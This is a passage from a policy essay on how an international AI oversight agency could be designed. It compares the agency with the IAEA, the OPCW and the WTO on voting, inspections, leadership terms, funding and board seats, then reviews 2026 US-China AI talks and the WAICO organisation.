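China would have no reason to accept the two middle rules. The last rule protects both powers and gives smaller states a real say, because the two powers could not pass anything without a majority of members. It would suit changes to the treaty, training limits and the budget, but not findings of breach, because each power could block a finding against itself. The IAEA uses different majorities for different decisions, and an AI agency could likewise make findings by simple majority and use a stricter voting rule for penalties.

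A second remedy is to make some steps automatic rather than leaving them to governments. After finding Iran in breach in June 2025, the Board took fifteen months to refer it to the Security Council. A treaty could instead require the agency to report certain events to every member within, say, two weeks. Those events should need little interpretation, such as a refused inspection or a missed deadline. MIRI's draft offers suitable deadlines, because countries would have to register their large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90. If the trigger were the word "non-compliance", governments would press the Director General not to use it, as they did in 2003.

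The same idea could apply to inspections. MIRI's draft has the Council approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, and requires consensus for all its proactive decisions. On that wording, either power could block an inspection on its own territory, though each could still use its own satellites and intelligence agencies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes against it within 12 hours. No country has ever asked for one, perhaps because it would look like an accusation, so making inspections hard to block does not guarantee that anyone will request them.

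Members can also undermine automatic rules by blocking appointments to the body that applies them, as happened at the World Trade Organization (WTO). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends the WTO's rule-based system as a model for AI. WTO members must accept the rulings of its dispute panels and appeals body unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States could not block rulings it disliked, so it blocked the appointment of new appeals judges, and the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI agency with automatic reports would need an equally firm rule for replacing its inspectors and chief.

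A single term of six or seven years would remove the Director General's need to campaign for reappointment. The treaty should also bar a Director General from taking another international post for a few years after leaving. It should name a deputy who takes over if the post falls vacant and cannot be a candidate for it. A single long term would leave members stuck with a bad choice for longer. They would need a way to dismiss the Director General for misconduct, but one that a single large contributor could not use to punish an unwelcome report.

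Assessed funding is better than relying on donors, but the IAEA's cash crisis in 2026 shows that large contributors can pay late. MIRI's draft would make this problem worse at first, because only the United States and China would pay. A fee on chips would spread the cost. At about $31,000 for an H100, a 1% fee would raise roughly $310 million for every million chips sold, more than the €171 million the IAEA budgets for all its verification. Oil companies in some maritime nations already pay into international oil-spill funds in a similar way. But one American company, Nvidia, sells most advanced AI chips, so the US government could still cut off much of the money. The agency would also need a reserve of at least a year's spending.

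Board seats are the part of the IAEA model that most needs a time limit. The 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board is still not in force, and most of the states designated in 1957 are still members. An AI agency could let its list of designated members expire every five years. If governments could not agree on a new list, the whole membership would elect members to those seats. The United States and China would almost certainly insist on permanent seats, but the time limit would still let other countries in as their AI industries grew. The threat of an election would also give the current holders a reason to bargain.

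### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of these designs is under consideration. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

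The two governments also used different names for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, since President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In a treaty, though, the choice of term would determine which systems inspectors could look at.

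In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip restrictions followed six days later. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

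Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November anyway. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI in general. Neither account mentions inspections, a secretariat or a vote, so neither government has yet had to decide how much authority it would give a body it did not control.

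WAICO is further along as an organisation but has the opposite gap in its membership. It had 38 signatories by late November, including Russia, according to Klerk.ru. *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* (The Business Times, 2026) noted that the first 29 included no G7 or EU country, and therefore not the United States. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed 168 schoolchildren, according to *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* (Tehran Times, 2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, WAICO faced the same kind of dispute over the Middle East as the IAEA within months of its founding.

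The incident channel is probably the most promising of these steps, because it requires little of either side and could produce rules that an agency would later need. To use it, American and Chinese officials will have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how soon to report one. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly had a hotline from 1963, the year their views on safeguards began to converge. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).
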